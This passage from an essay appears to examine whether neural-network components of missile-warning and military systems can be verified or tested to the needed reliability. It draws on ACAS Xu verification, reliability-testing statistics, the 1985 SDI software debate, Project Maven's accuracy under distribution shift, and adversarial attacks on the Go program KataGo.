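All ten properties concern a single output from a single network, but whether two aircraft collide depends on a series of outputs and on how the aircraft move after each one. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) set out to verify the networks together with the aircraft's motion. They made generous assumptions: perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeys every advisory exactly and immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

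Their method works backwards from near-collisions, in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and within 500 feet of each other horizontally. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid, so that the networks had a finite number of possible inputs, and divided all possible near-collisions into about 1.27 million groups. For each group, the program calculated where the aircraft could have been a second earlier, ran the networks to see which of those positions would have produced the advisory that led to the near-collision, and repeated the step from those positions. If it got back to a point where the aircraft were still out of range of each other, it had found a path from a safe start to a near-collision.

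It usually found one within a minute, and the original networks, without rounded inputs, failed in the same encounters. In one, the intruder was overtaking from behind and the other aircraft was already moving out of the way, but the system turned that aircraft back into the intruder's path. In another, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near-collision, just as the intruder's direction passed from −180 to +180 degrees. Both numbers mean "directly behind", but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the failure.

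A narrower proof did succeed. With the aircraft's own speed limited to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, the program found the system safe in all 3.7 million cases it had to check, which took 32 minutes. But this proof covers only the version with rounded inputs. The original version failed at 964 feet per second.

Random simulation would probably have missed that failure. Bak and Tran ran 150 million simulations of encounters in which the aircraft were also closing vertically, and found about seven near-collisions. The system's own aircraft was flying at 343 feet per second or slower in all of them.

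These results concern an early prototype, and a system that sometimes causes a collision may still prevent many more. For military use, the assumption about the intruder is more worrying. Bak and Tran note that a faster intruder manoeuvring with hostile intent can clearly defeat the system. An air force has to include such intruders in its model, although civil aviation can reasonably leave them out.

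### Rounding errors

A proof about a network normally treats its arithmetic as exact, but computers round the results. In the 32-bit arithmetic that the ACAS Xu networks use, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216, so (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 gives 0, but (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 gives 1. Two computers that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore get different results, and they may choose different turns when two advisories have almost equal scores. This is an example of Fetzer's gap between a program and a physical machine.

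The verifier also uses rounded arithmetic. Katz and colleagues chose it for Reluplex because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. Reluplex measured its accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues say these checks increase confidence in the results but do not guarantee them. Bak and Tran avoid the problem by running the network on each rounded input instead of reasoning about its equations, but this is practical only for few inputs.

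Rounding errors are tiny, so they matter mainly when two answers have nearly the same score. Engineers can allow for them by proving that the right answer scores higher than the others by a clear margin. If they haven't, an adversary with precise control over the inputs could search for ones that produce near-ties.

### Verifiers in 2026

Developers of verifiers compare their tools in an annual competition. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and thirteen tools entered in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

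Verification tools have improved greatly since Reluplex. Three tools settled all 186 combinations of ACAS Xu network and property, including those on which Reluplex ran out of time. They had 116 seconds for each combination and usually needed only a few. α,β-CROWN, which won the competition, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in its main part. It also proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about ten thousand times as many as an ACAS Xu network.

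A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify, though. On two small vision transformers, a newer type of image network, with fewer than 80,000 parameters each, the winner proved 123 of 200 properties. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200. That may be a real advance, but ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere. A false proof would also be hard to catch here, because the people who set these problems had removed most of the images with known counterexamples. On a set of traffic-sign classifiers, no tool proved any of the 45 properties, and the winner found counterexamples for 36 of them.

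Verifiers are software and have bugs. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect, sometimes because a tool claimed a violation without supplying a valid counterexample. An unfinished new tool had the most incorrect answers, 955, but the fourth-placed tool had 94 and the winner had one. The true answer is usually unknown, so the organisers generally count a proof as wrong only if another tool produces a counterexample, and a violation that every tool missed would go unnoticed. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no incorrect answers. Bak and a colleague created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. In the longer term, Ladner and colleagues want verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check, which would make it less important who or what wrote the verifier.

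Rounding has also caused trouble in verification competitions. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a tiny amount, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another refuted it with a counterexample that the rules allowed. The 2026 rules require the input to stay exactly within its limits. But the organisers still have to run the network on a computer to get its output, and they concede that the result in borderline cases may depend on which computer they use.

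### Why a missile is not a range of pixel values

Some properties in the competition require a controller to remain stable, or an output to rise whenever an input does. Nearly all the properties for image classifiers concern robustness. The verifier must show that when the network classifies a picture correctly, its answer stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount.

Even this is difficult to achieve with high accuracy. One classifier, trained to be easy to verify, correctly labeled 83.5% of a standard set of small photographs. For 66.0% of the photographs, the verification program α,β-CROWN could prove that the label was correct and would stay the same if each pixel's brightness changed by up to two steps on a scale from 0 to 255. For changes of up to eight steps, a network trained for that purpose labeled 57.2% of the photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN could verify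 35.5%.

For missile warning, such a proof would show that slight noise in an archived image would not change the network's answer. It would show little about how the network would handle a kind of cloud that the archive doesn't contain. A robust answer can also be wrong, since a network could classify every slightly altered picture of the moon as a missile.

The country wants a proof that the classifier never reports a missile when there is none, but this is hard to state as a condition on pixels. In an infrared image, for example, a missile might appear as one bright pixel on a dark background. The missile could be anywhere, so a range that covers all such images must let every pixel vary from dark to bright. That range also includes the completely dark image of an empty sky. Images without missiles have the same problem. A fire or a sunlit cloud can brighten any pixel, so a range that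 covers all of these images also includes images with missiles.

Verifiers accept lists of ranges, so an engineer could write a range for each position of the bright pixel. But the list would also need entries for each type of missile, viewing angle and background, including those nobody has recorded. Even a complete list could not distinguish a rocket plume from a sunlit cloud that produces the same image.

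ACAS Xu escapes this problem because its networks copy a table that contains the right answers. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a design that combines the networks with the table, in which a verifier divides the possible inputs into boxes and checks whether the network's advisories agree with the table's in each box. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) proposes a way to shrink the table without neural networks. Missile warning has no table that gives the right answer for every image. If it had one, engineers would need a neural network only to save memory.

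One way around the problem is to put a second network in front of the classifier. Ladner and colleagues include a set of problems in which a generator network draws a road scene from five numbers, one of which is the distance to the vehicle ahead. Another network uses the picture to estimate that distance. The verifier treats both as a single network and checks that the estimate stays close to the original distance, so the property is stated in metres rather than pixels. But the proof covers only scenes that the generator can draw, and a generator trained on the images available in September 1960 would presumably not have drawn a moonrise over Thule.

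In missile warning, the best candidate for verification is a component that works on measured quantities, as the false-track software does. If a small network decided which tracks to discard, a verifier could probably prove that it never discards a track within stated limits of speed, altitude and rate of climb, which would be a useful guarantee against missed launches. Some false alarms could be prevented in the same way. At Thule, a proof that the program never reports anything too slow to be a missile would have ruled out the alarm even if nobody had thought of the moon. However, the program would have had to wait for the second radar fan before reporting a real missile.

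Such a guarantee takes the measurements as given. Other software has to find the track in the infrared images and calculate its speed and altitude. If that software misses a faint missile against a bright cloud, the verified network never receives the track.

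## Theory: how much safety testing can show

When engineers cannot prove that a component is safe, they can run it many times and count the failures. They can do this with any component, including the software that finds tracks in infrared images, without knowing how it works inside. But a warning system must fail very rarely, and showing that it does takes a very long test.

### Three divided by the number of trials

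Suppose a program fails with probability *p* on each use, independently of other uses. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Butler and Finelli (1991) base their analysis on this formula in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*.

A tester who has seen *n* trials without a failure wants to know how large *p* could still be. By the usual standard of 95% confidence, the tester rules out any *p* so large that the program would have had less than a 5% chance of a clean record. The largest *p* that remains is the one for which

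(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When *p* is small, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is almost equal to e⁻ⁿᵖ. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, *np* must be about 3, which gives

p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 clean trials, a tester can claim a failure probability below 0.3% but nothing lower. To claim a rate below one failure in a million uses, the tester needs about three million clean trials. If the program fails once during the test, the total needed rises to about 4.7 million. To claim a rate below one failure in a billion hours, the tester needs three billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

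By this rule, if about 83 of the tracks in the trial of the American false-track software were real missiles and the software missed none of them, it could still miss up to 3.6% of missiles, or one in 28. To show that it misses fewer than one in a thousand, the testers would need 3,000 real missiles, which would take 50 years to collect at about five a month. False tracks are far more plentiful, so it is much easier to measure how well the software removes them.

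All of this depends on the trials being representative, which means that each kind of input must appear in them as often as it does in actual use. Engineers call this distribution of inputs the operational profile. If a system is tested only on clear nights, even three million trials don't support a claim about how it will perform on cloudy nights.

### Why a billion hours is out of reach

The figure of one failure in a billion hours comes from civil aviation's limit for catastrophic failures. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that even if a fleet of 1,000 aircraft met this limit, it would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

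Testers can save time by running many copies of a system at once, but not enough to make such testing practical. Butler and Finelli, at NASA, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A tester running one copy would wait 1,141,550 years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would still be 114 years.

Tests find failures and programmers fix the faults that caused them, but the gains shrink as testing continues. Littlewood and Strigini give figures from tests of a command and control system. The estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units of running time after the 40th failure and 1,054 after the 130th. That time had grown less than fourfold, while the total time spent on testing had grown nearly twelvefold. Faults that cause frequent failures appear early and programmers remove them, so each later fault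 takes longer to find and fixing it makes less difference. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

A fix can also introduce a new fault, and the only direct way to rule this out is another long run without failures. Retraining a neural network is an extreme case because it can change the network's answer to any input, including those it used to get right.

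Engineers might shorten the test by using what they already know about the program. Littlewood and Strigini analyze this with Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a belief about the failure rate and revises it as evidence comes in. If the assessor knows almost nothing beforehand, a program that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing has a probability of *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*) of running for another *t* hours without failing. For example, a program that has run for a year without failing has an even chance of running for another year.

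Suppose the assessor believes before the test that the program has an even chance of running for *b* hours without failing. In the simplest version of the formula, *t*₀ hours of testing without a failure raise that figure to *b* + *t*₀. To reach a million hours after a thousand-hour test, the assessor must have started with a figure of 999,000, so nearly all the confidence would come from the prior belief.

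The developers' past record is a weak basis for such a strong belief. If a method of writing software has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, the standard estimate of its chance of succeeding again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the estimated chance that the next product falls short is therefore one in twelve. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining such a record with tests helps, but not dramatically.

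Assessors can justify a lower estimate of failure from the same tests if they have good reason to think that a program contains no dangerous fault. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure of this but has no idea how often the program would fail if it did contain one. After *n* clean trials, the probability of failure on the next use is then at most about 0.04/*n*, roughly 25 times lower than the estimate without that confidence. This could help with a small verified network that processes speeds and altitudes, but not with a learned image classifier, because nobody could be 90% sure that it never mislabels a picture.

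*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a later method for assessing systems of a particular design using only simple arithmetic. Suppose a complex program fails on one use in 10,000, and a much simpler backup has a one in 1,000 chance of containing any fault. The chance that both fail on the same use is then at most one in ten million. In a warning system, however, the backup, like the two-sensor rule, could protect against only one of the two kinds of error.

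Another option is to design the system so that it doesn't need such reliable software. According to Littlewood and Strigini, British guidelines for nuclear power told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000. By the 3/*n* rule, 30,000 representative trials without a failure would support that figure, which makes for a large but feasible test. Other safeguards then have to provide any further safety the system needs.

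### Two sensors and a common cause

Moderately reliable safeguards can combine into a highly reliable system, which seems to remove the need for enormous tests, but the system's reliability depends on whether the safeguards fail independently. Butler and Finelli give the example of three separately written versions of a program, which run once a second and vote on the answer. Each version fails once in a million runs. The chance that two fail together in a given hour is about one in a hundred million if the versions fail independently, but could be as high as one in a hundred if they do not.

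The same arithmetic applies to a warning system that requires two sensors to agree. Suppose, for illustration, that each sensor raises one false alarm a year, at a random moment, and that two alarms coincide if they are within ten minutes of each other. The second sensor's alarm must then fall within a 20-minute window, from ten minutes before the first sensor's alarm to ten minutes after it. A year has about 526,000 minutes, so false alarms coincide about 20/526,000, or 0.00004, times a year, which is about once in 26,000 years.

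Suppose that 1% of each sensor's false alarms have a cause that disturbs both sensors at once. These shared causes would produce one coincidence a century, over 200 times as many as chance produces. If engineers made each sensor's separate errors ten times rarer, chance coincidences would become a hundred times rarer, but shared causes would still produce one a century.

The share of common causes therefore matters far more than the quality of either sensor, and it is very hard to measure. To show with 95% confidence that coincidences happen less than once a century, an observer would have to watch both sensors for 300 years and see no coincidences.

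A sunlit cloud that causes a false alarm on a satellite should not cause one on a radar. But both sensors may send their data through the same software or depend on the same database. Both may also correctly detect a civilian rocket that the software then misclassifies as a weapon. An attacker would look for such a shared weakness and choose when to exploit it, so failures can't be assumed to occur at random times.

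Separately written programs also tend to fail on the same inputs. Littlewood and Strigini report that in several experiments, combining versions improved reliability much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. This is partly because some inputs are hard for everyone, so if one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini find clear evidence of some benefit but no agreement about how much. Two neural networks trained on the same archive of launches would probably share many weaknesses, since neither was trained on the cases missing from the archive.

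Redundancy can itself add faults. *Design for validation* describes an experimental F-16 fighter with three computer channels, which the developers left unsynchronised so that lightning or interference would be less likely to disable all three. Most anomalies in flight tests came from oversights in joining systems that teams had developed separately. Many involved unexpected interactions between the unsynchronised channels and the software that managed the redundancy.

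### How often an alarm is real

An officer who knows a system's false-alarm rate still cannot work out how likely an alarm is to be real without also knowing how likely an attack is. Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that a system never misses an attack and raises one false alarm a year, and that the chance of an attack in any year is one in 10,000. Over 10,000 years the system would raise about 10,000 false alarms and one true one, so about one alarm in 10,000 would be real.

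If better software cut false alarms to one a century, the same 10,000 years would bring 100 false alarms and one true one. About 1% of alarms would be real, a hundredfold improvement, but an officer who dismissed every alarm would still be right about 99% of the time. The table shows how the result changes as an attack becomes more likely.

| Assumed chance of attack | Alarm is real, with one false alarm a year | Alarm is real, with one false alarm a century |
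|---|---|---|
| Calm: 1 in 10,000 in a year | 0.01% | 1% |
| Tension: 1 in 100 in a year | 1% | 50% |
| Crisis: 1 in 10 in a week | 84% | 99.8% |

Each column describes one system, with the same error rates in every row. Only the chance of an attack changes, and no test of the system measures that. If officials in a crisis believe the chance of an attack that week is one in ten when it is really one in a thousand, they will think an alarm from the worse system is 84% likely to be real when the true figure is 5%.

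False alarms are also probably more common in a crisis than in peacetime, because both sides put forces on alert, fly unusual missions and may jam each other's sensors. The crisis row does not include this increase. If the worse system's false alarms rose to one a week, an alarm would be real 9% of the time instead of 84%. Even a false-alarm rate measured correctly over ten quiet years would therefore be wrong for such a crisis.

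### The missing operational profile

An example shows how large this error can be. Suppose a classifier never fails on ordinary signals but fails on one in ten of the signals it receives during jamming, and that jamming affects one signal in a million in peacetime. Three million representative peacetime trials would include about three jammed signals, and the classifier would have roughly a 74% chance of passing them all. If it did, the tester would claim a failure rate below one in a million, which would be true in peacetime. If an enemy jammed half of all signals in wartime, the same classifier would fail on one signal in twenty.

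If testers knew that half the signals would be jammed, they could use jammed signals in half the trials, and the weakness would appear almost at once. But nobody knows the operational profile of a nuclear war. Littlewood and Strigini add that engineers could not convert a reliability figure from one environment to another, because they had no way to measure how much harder the second environment was.

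Paul Scharre, the analyst who described the Pentagon's AI priorities, raised this problem in a public debate in January 2025. According to Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3*, he asked, "What is the training data set that we would use for nuclear war?" and answered that, thankfully, there is none. He expected AI to do badly in a nuclear crisis because it performs poorly in conditions outside its training data. He was especially worried about a system that worked well in peacetime, since its record would encourage people to rely on it when conditions changed.

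His opponent, the former Pentagon official Sarah Mineiro, argued that AI should help with recognising patterns, classifying objects and working out flight paths, which would give the president more time to think. Her case is good for flight paths, because missile tests and regional wars provide real launches every month, and a missile obeys the same physics in a nuclear war. Scharre's objection is stronger for classifying signals during a large attack. Hundreds of missiles might rise at once among decoys and nuclear explosions while the enemy attacked the sensors themselves, and no archive contains data from such conditions.

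Avoiding machine learning would not solve the problem. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, note that older automated systems, which follow rules written by people, also tend to perform poorly in novel situations. The people who write the rules have no experience of nuclear war either.

### The missile-defence dispute of 1985

Computer scientists had argued publicly about the same gap forty years earlier. In March 1983 President Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete", and the Pentagon set up the Strategic Defense Initiative to research one. The defence's software would have to detect an attack, tell warheads from decoys and direct weapons in orbit. David Parnas, a software engineer who had spent eight years on programs for military aircraft, joined a panel advising on the computing. He resigned in June 1985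 and sent eight short essays with his resignation letter. The essays were published together as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985).

Parnas argued that programmers must make assumptions about enemy weapons to write software that recognises them, and that the enemy could change those weapons on the day of battle. Nobody could know which sensors and communication links would survive. Nor could anyone test the software under realistic conditions, and he knew of no large software system that had entered service without such tests. Even thorough tests leave faults, which programmers normally fix in the field. The Navy flew programmers out to its ships by helicopter to do this, but a nuclear war would be over before anyone could fix the faults. He concluded that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded."

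He also explained why testing gives less assurance about software than about a bridge. In most traditional engineering, a small change in the load causes a small change in the result, so an engineer can test a few cases and infer the results for all the cases in between. Software can behave quite differently in two nearly identical situations, as the ACAS Xu networks did when an intruder passed directly behind the aircraft.

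The remaining members of the panel replied that December in the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985). They agreed that the software would contain errors and that no full-scale test was possible short of war, but said the same was true of American nuclear missiles, which people trusted. If a missile hits its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can assume that about 80% will hit their targets in a war, because one missile's failure doesn't normally cause another's.

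The group therefore proposed to make the defence more like the missiles. Small clusters of satellites would choose their own targets, with little central coordination, so that engineers could test one cluster at a time and infer how the whole system would perform. Uncoordinated clusters would sometimes fire at the same missile. From preliminary simulations, the group estimated that this would require only about 20% more shots, which it considered worthwhile for simpler software.

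This was a serious answer to the difficulty of testing a very large program, and it anticipated much good engineering practice. Bowyer (2002) describes a debate at MIT in which two members of the Eastport group, Danny Cohen and Charles Seitz, defended it against Parnas and the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum. But the argument assumes that the satellite groups fail independently. If there are 100 satellite groups and each has an independent 10% chance of failing, at least 80 will almost certainly work. If the 10% is instead the chance that the enemy has a decoy that deceives them all, there is a 10% chance that none will work. The Eastport group hoped that different manufacturers would make different mistakes. They might have made different mistakes in their code, but all of them would have relied on much the same intelligence about Soviet decoys.

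Parnas and the Eastport group also judged the system by different standards. Parnas held it to Reagan's promise, while the group expected early versions only to make a Soviet planner less sure that an attack would succeed. A defence might do that even if its performance was uncertain.

Dividing a system into independent parts helps a warning system less than it helps a missile defense. If one group of satellites in a missile defense fails, some missiles get through, but the other groups can still intercept the rest. In a warning system, each group adds its own false alarms, and a single one may be enough to start a crisis. If 100 independent groups each raised one false alarm a century, commanders would receive an average of one a year.

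The United States never built the full system, so events did not settle the dispute. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, examined the question in *SDI* (1988). The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management*, which disputes the office's finding, reports it as a "significant probability" of catastrophic failure caused by software. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says ‘Star Wars’ Wouldn’t Work* described the finding more strongly, saying that such a failure was likely the first time the system was used. The missile-defence office's own study, *Strategic Defense Initiative Organization software testing initiative*, found that the testing technology it expected to have would fall short of what the system needed.

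In a later reply to Parnas, Halpern argued in The New Atlantis that software is unusually easy to test, because testing doesn't wear it out and it always gives the same output for the same input under the same conditions. These properties make tests easy to repeat, but repeating a test on the same input doesn't increase *n* in the 3/*n* rule, because *n* counts separate draws from the operational profile.

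### Simulated wars

Simulation is the usual answer to Scharre's question, as it was to Parnas's objection. A simulator can produce any number of attacks that nobody has seen, and engineers can use them to train and test a classifier. The Eastport group thought simulation of unprecedented thoroughness could largely, but not completely, replace traditional testing. It relied on simulation for the parts of the defence that still needed central coordination, such as deciding which warheads to intercept in mid-flight.

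The group also warned that engineers often overlook validation, which means making sure that a simulation is realistic. It recommended several simulators, built separately and checked against one another by independent experts. This would catch many programming errors. But the group also wanted all the simulators to use the same models, so that they would give similar results for similar inputs. If those models misrepresented a Soviet decoy, every simulator would make the same mistake, and their agreement would look like evidence that they were realistic.

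Engineers can check parts of a simulator against real data. They can compare a simulated rocket plume with recordings of real launches, and test a model of jamming against real jammers on a range. Checking how the parts combine, or which tactics the enemy would choose, is much harder. For these, the realism of the simulation is an environmental assumption like any other.

Littlewood and Strigini suggest allowing for such an assumption cautiously, by estimating the probability that it is true and counting the system as failing whenever it is false. The result is similar to that for a proof based on an incomplete world model. If experts think there is a 5% chance that the simulator is wrong in a way that matters, a cautious estimate of the classifier's failure rate in a real attack is about 5%, however many simulated attacks it classifies correctly.

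## Tests outside the training conditions

Testers can also measure how a finished system performs in conditions that differ from its training data. Engineers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the data used to build and test a system and the data it receives in use. Armed forces seldom publish such measurements, and the few that are public show large drops in accuracy.

### Two cues that look the same

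Training adjusts a network until its answers fit the examples, and any pattern in the examples will serve. Suppose that every tank in an archive of desert photographs has a turret and is darker than the ground, and that nothing else in the archive has either feature. Let *s* be 1 if the program finds the outline of a turret and 0 if it doesn't, and let *c* be 1 if the object is darker than the ground and 0 if it isn't. The program reports a tank when

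w × s + (1 − w) × c > 0.5

Training sets *w* to a value from 0 to 1. In the desert, *s* and *c* are always equal, so every tank scores 1 and everything else scores 0, whatever *w* is. The archive therefore provides no reason to prefer one value to another, but the choice matters in snow, where *s* and *c* can differ.

| Object | s | c | Answer if w = 0.8 | Answer if w = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
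| Tank on sand | 1 | 1 | Tank | Tank |
| Truck on sand | 0 | 0 | No tank | No tank |
| Dark truck on snow | 0 | 1 | No tank | Tank |
| Snow-covered tank | 1 | 0 | Tank | No tank |

Testers usually keep some photographs out of training and use them for the test. That wouldn't help here, because both versions get every desert photograph right.

In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, mostly at Google, called this problem underspecification. They trained sets of networks that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. Networks in the same set scored almost the same on ordinary test data, but their scores varied more under changed conditions, such as photographs of the retina from a type of camera missing from the training data. A good score on ordinary test data therefore doesn't establish how a network will behave under other conditions, and evidence about one network may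 not hold for another trained the same way.

### The Air Force's missile detector

An experimental US Air Force program for recognising targets had this problem, according to Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence officer quoted in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program did well on data from a sensor that viewed the ground at a slant and searched for one surface-to-surface missile. When testers gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", though its confidence was 90%.

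An analyst who trusted that confidence score would expect one answer in ten to be wrong, but three in four were. Simpson was more worried by the overconfidence than by the low accuracy, and he blamed the training data. His concern applies to the Pentagon's planned tool for identifying missile threats, which would attach a confidence score to every alert. Engineers can adjust such scores to match the error rate on test data, but when the data change, accuracy may fall and the scores may no longer match the error rate.

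Simpson's figures are spoken approximations. He did not say how many images were used or how many possible answers the program had to choose from. If it only had to choose between "missile" and "no missile", 25% is worse than chance, but it might be better than chance if the program chose among ten types of weapon. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so nobody outside the Air Force can tell which change made the program perform worse. Military Times, which dates the result to 2021, reports that the program failed "in real conditions", but Simpson was describing a test.

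For missile warning, the change of sensor is most relevant, because the Space Force is replacing its warning satellites. Engineers know about that change in advance and can test for it, as the Air Force did, but they may still find it hard to correct. Missy Cummings, a former Navy aviator who studies what she calls brittle AI, told Defense One that the problem comes from having too many images of one type or from one vantage point. Developers of driverless cars can film more streets, but images of Russian missiles from every angle are harder to get.

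### Maven in the desert, the jungle and the snow

Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video, has been used over more kinds of terrain than any other military vision system with a public record. Its best-known accuracy figures come from a 2024 Bloomberg report. According to York (2024), in *NYT: Project Maven AI Having Mixed Results on Ukraine's Battlefields*, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and 30% in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* describes the same comparison as a test of how well Maven and analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps identified objects in general, not just tanks. Military Times repeated the figures in March 2026 as if they were current, giving Maven's accuracy in bad weather or poor visibility as "below 30%".

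None of these accounts gives a date for the Army's measurements, which are at least two years old and may be older. The accounts also give no figure for soldiers in snow, who presumably did worse than 84% too. Katrina Manson, the Bloomberg journalist who has since written a book on Maven, told The Wire China that the team struggled to judge its algorithms partly because it had no baseline for human performance. The 84% figure may therefore describe one set of tests better than it describes soldiers in general.

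More figures came out with Manson's book in 2026, in that interview and two reviews, Kraus's *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (2026) and *Point, click, destroy* (2026).

| Place | Reported performance | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Somalia, from 2017 | More than half of detections wrong | Kraus |
| Afghanistan | 70% success | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Philippines | 30% accuracy or lower | The Wire China |
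| Ukraine, early 2022 | 10% to 30%, before retraining | The Wire China |
| Ukraine, long after deployment | Ten wrong detections per square kilometre | *Point, click, destroy* |

These numbers don't all measure the same thing. A detector that finds most of the tanks in an area can still be wrong in most of its detections if it also marks many rocks as tanks. At ten wrong detections per square kilometre, a search of an area ten kilometres by ten would produce a thousand. But the drop between Afghanistan and the Philippines is too large to be explained by different definitions. Manson attributes it to different objects and a green background.

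The war in Ukraine also provides the best evidence that engineers can repair such a failure. The first algorithms could not recognise objects in snow or tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off. The Americans used more satellites to photograph the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv and had the suppliers retrain the algorithms, sometimes overnight, as Manson says in Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine*. By May, about three months after the invasion, the 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing possible targets to the Ukrainians, and on its busiest day it passed on 267.

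That recovery needed time and a stationary enemy. An attack by intercontinental missiles would be over in about half an hour, and there would be no images from earlier attacks of that kind to retrain on. Retraining can also cause problems in a long conventional war. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) points out that repeatedly tuning a system for one theatre can make it worse in others, including some that were in its training data. Such failures can be hard to detect, the paper adds, because nobody can fully inspect the basis of the system's decisions.

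The Pentagon has since tried to collect the data before a war starts. In 2023 it began a large effort to gather images of Chinese vessels, and it has shown the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that can recognise a Chinese destroyer. According to Manson, accuracy is still lower than anyone would want. On drone boats with a single camera, a drop of ocean spray on the lens can interrupt tracking.

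### What war does to data

In *Known Unknowns*, written for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Arthur Holland Michel (2021) argues that autonomous systems will not always perform in use as they did in testing, and that some of their failures will be "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate". UNIDIR (2021) says such a system needs data from its surroundings that are complete, relevant, accurate and aligned with the data for which engineers developed and tested it. UNIDIR also describes conflict environments as harsh, dynamic, complex and adversarial.

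Maven's history includes examples of conditions that differ from those in training. Spray on the only lens makes the data incomplete, and battle damage changes the objects that the algorithm has to recognise, as when a tank loses its turret. Enemies also camouflage their equipment. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets because they are all camouflaged. He thinks it works well in large offensives against uncamouflaged targets, which suggests that the same software could deserve trust in one operation but not in another.

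Many of these failures can be anticipated, at least in part. Testers could expect an algorithm trained in the desert to do badly in snow, even if they couldn't predict how badly. They can vary the weather, the angle and the sensor one at a time, and where performance falls, they can narrow the conditions in which commanders may use the system. Holland Michel's phrase "impossible to anticipate" better fits changes that nobody has thought of or that an enemy has chosen.

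### An adversary in a fully known world

In war, an unfamiliar environment and a clever enemy usually occur together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes to a failure. Experiments with the board game Go separate the two. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. A program can apply the rules exactly, and nothing outside the board affects the game. In Zave and Jackson's formula, this means all the domain knowledge is true.

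KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, learned mostly by playing against itself and is far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes how researchers trained a second program solely to beat it. This program learned by playing against a fixed version of KataGo, and its training took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

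The new program won more than 99% of games when KataGo chose its moves without looking ahead, and more than 97% when KataGo searched far enough ahead to play at a superhuman level. But even amateurs could beat the new program. Its best-known strategy leads KataGo to form a ring of stones that KataGo treats as secure until it is too late to save it. Human experts learned the strategy and used it to consistently beat KataGo and other leading programs.

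KataGo's weakness did not depend on any unknown fact about the world. The program had a superb record over a vast number of games, but ordinary opponents almost never steered play into the positions that exposed this weakness. Under the 3/*n* rule, a million trials without a failure support a claim only about games like those in the trials, and an adversary can choose a different kind of game. The researchers had expected Go to be a favourable case, because a program that trains against an opponent should already have encountered its worst weaknesses.

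Defences have so far not closed the gap. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried three:

- They trained the program on positions that people had constructed to show the weakness.
- They trained attacker and defender in alternation, so that the defender met each new attack.
- They replaced the type of neural network.

Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a new adversary that the researchers trained against the defended program. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring strategy, so the defended programs had learned to counter particular examples of the strategy but not the strategy in general.

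The same pattern appears in research on image classifiers. *Position* (2025), a paper about the kind of robustness proofs that verifiers produce, describes a cycle in which researchers design a defence against a specific attack and others then get round it with a new one. For example, training on altered images stopped attacks that altered an image in one step, so attackers began using several steps. *Position* concludes that a defence offers limited protection against a motivated attacker, who needs to find only one attack that nobody has defended against.

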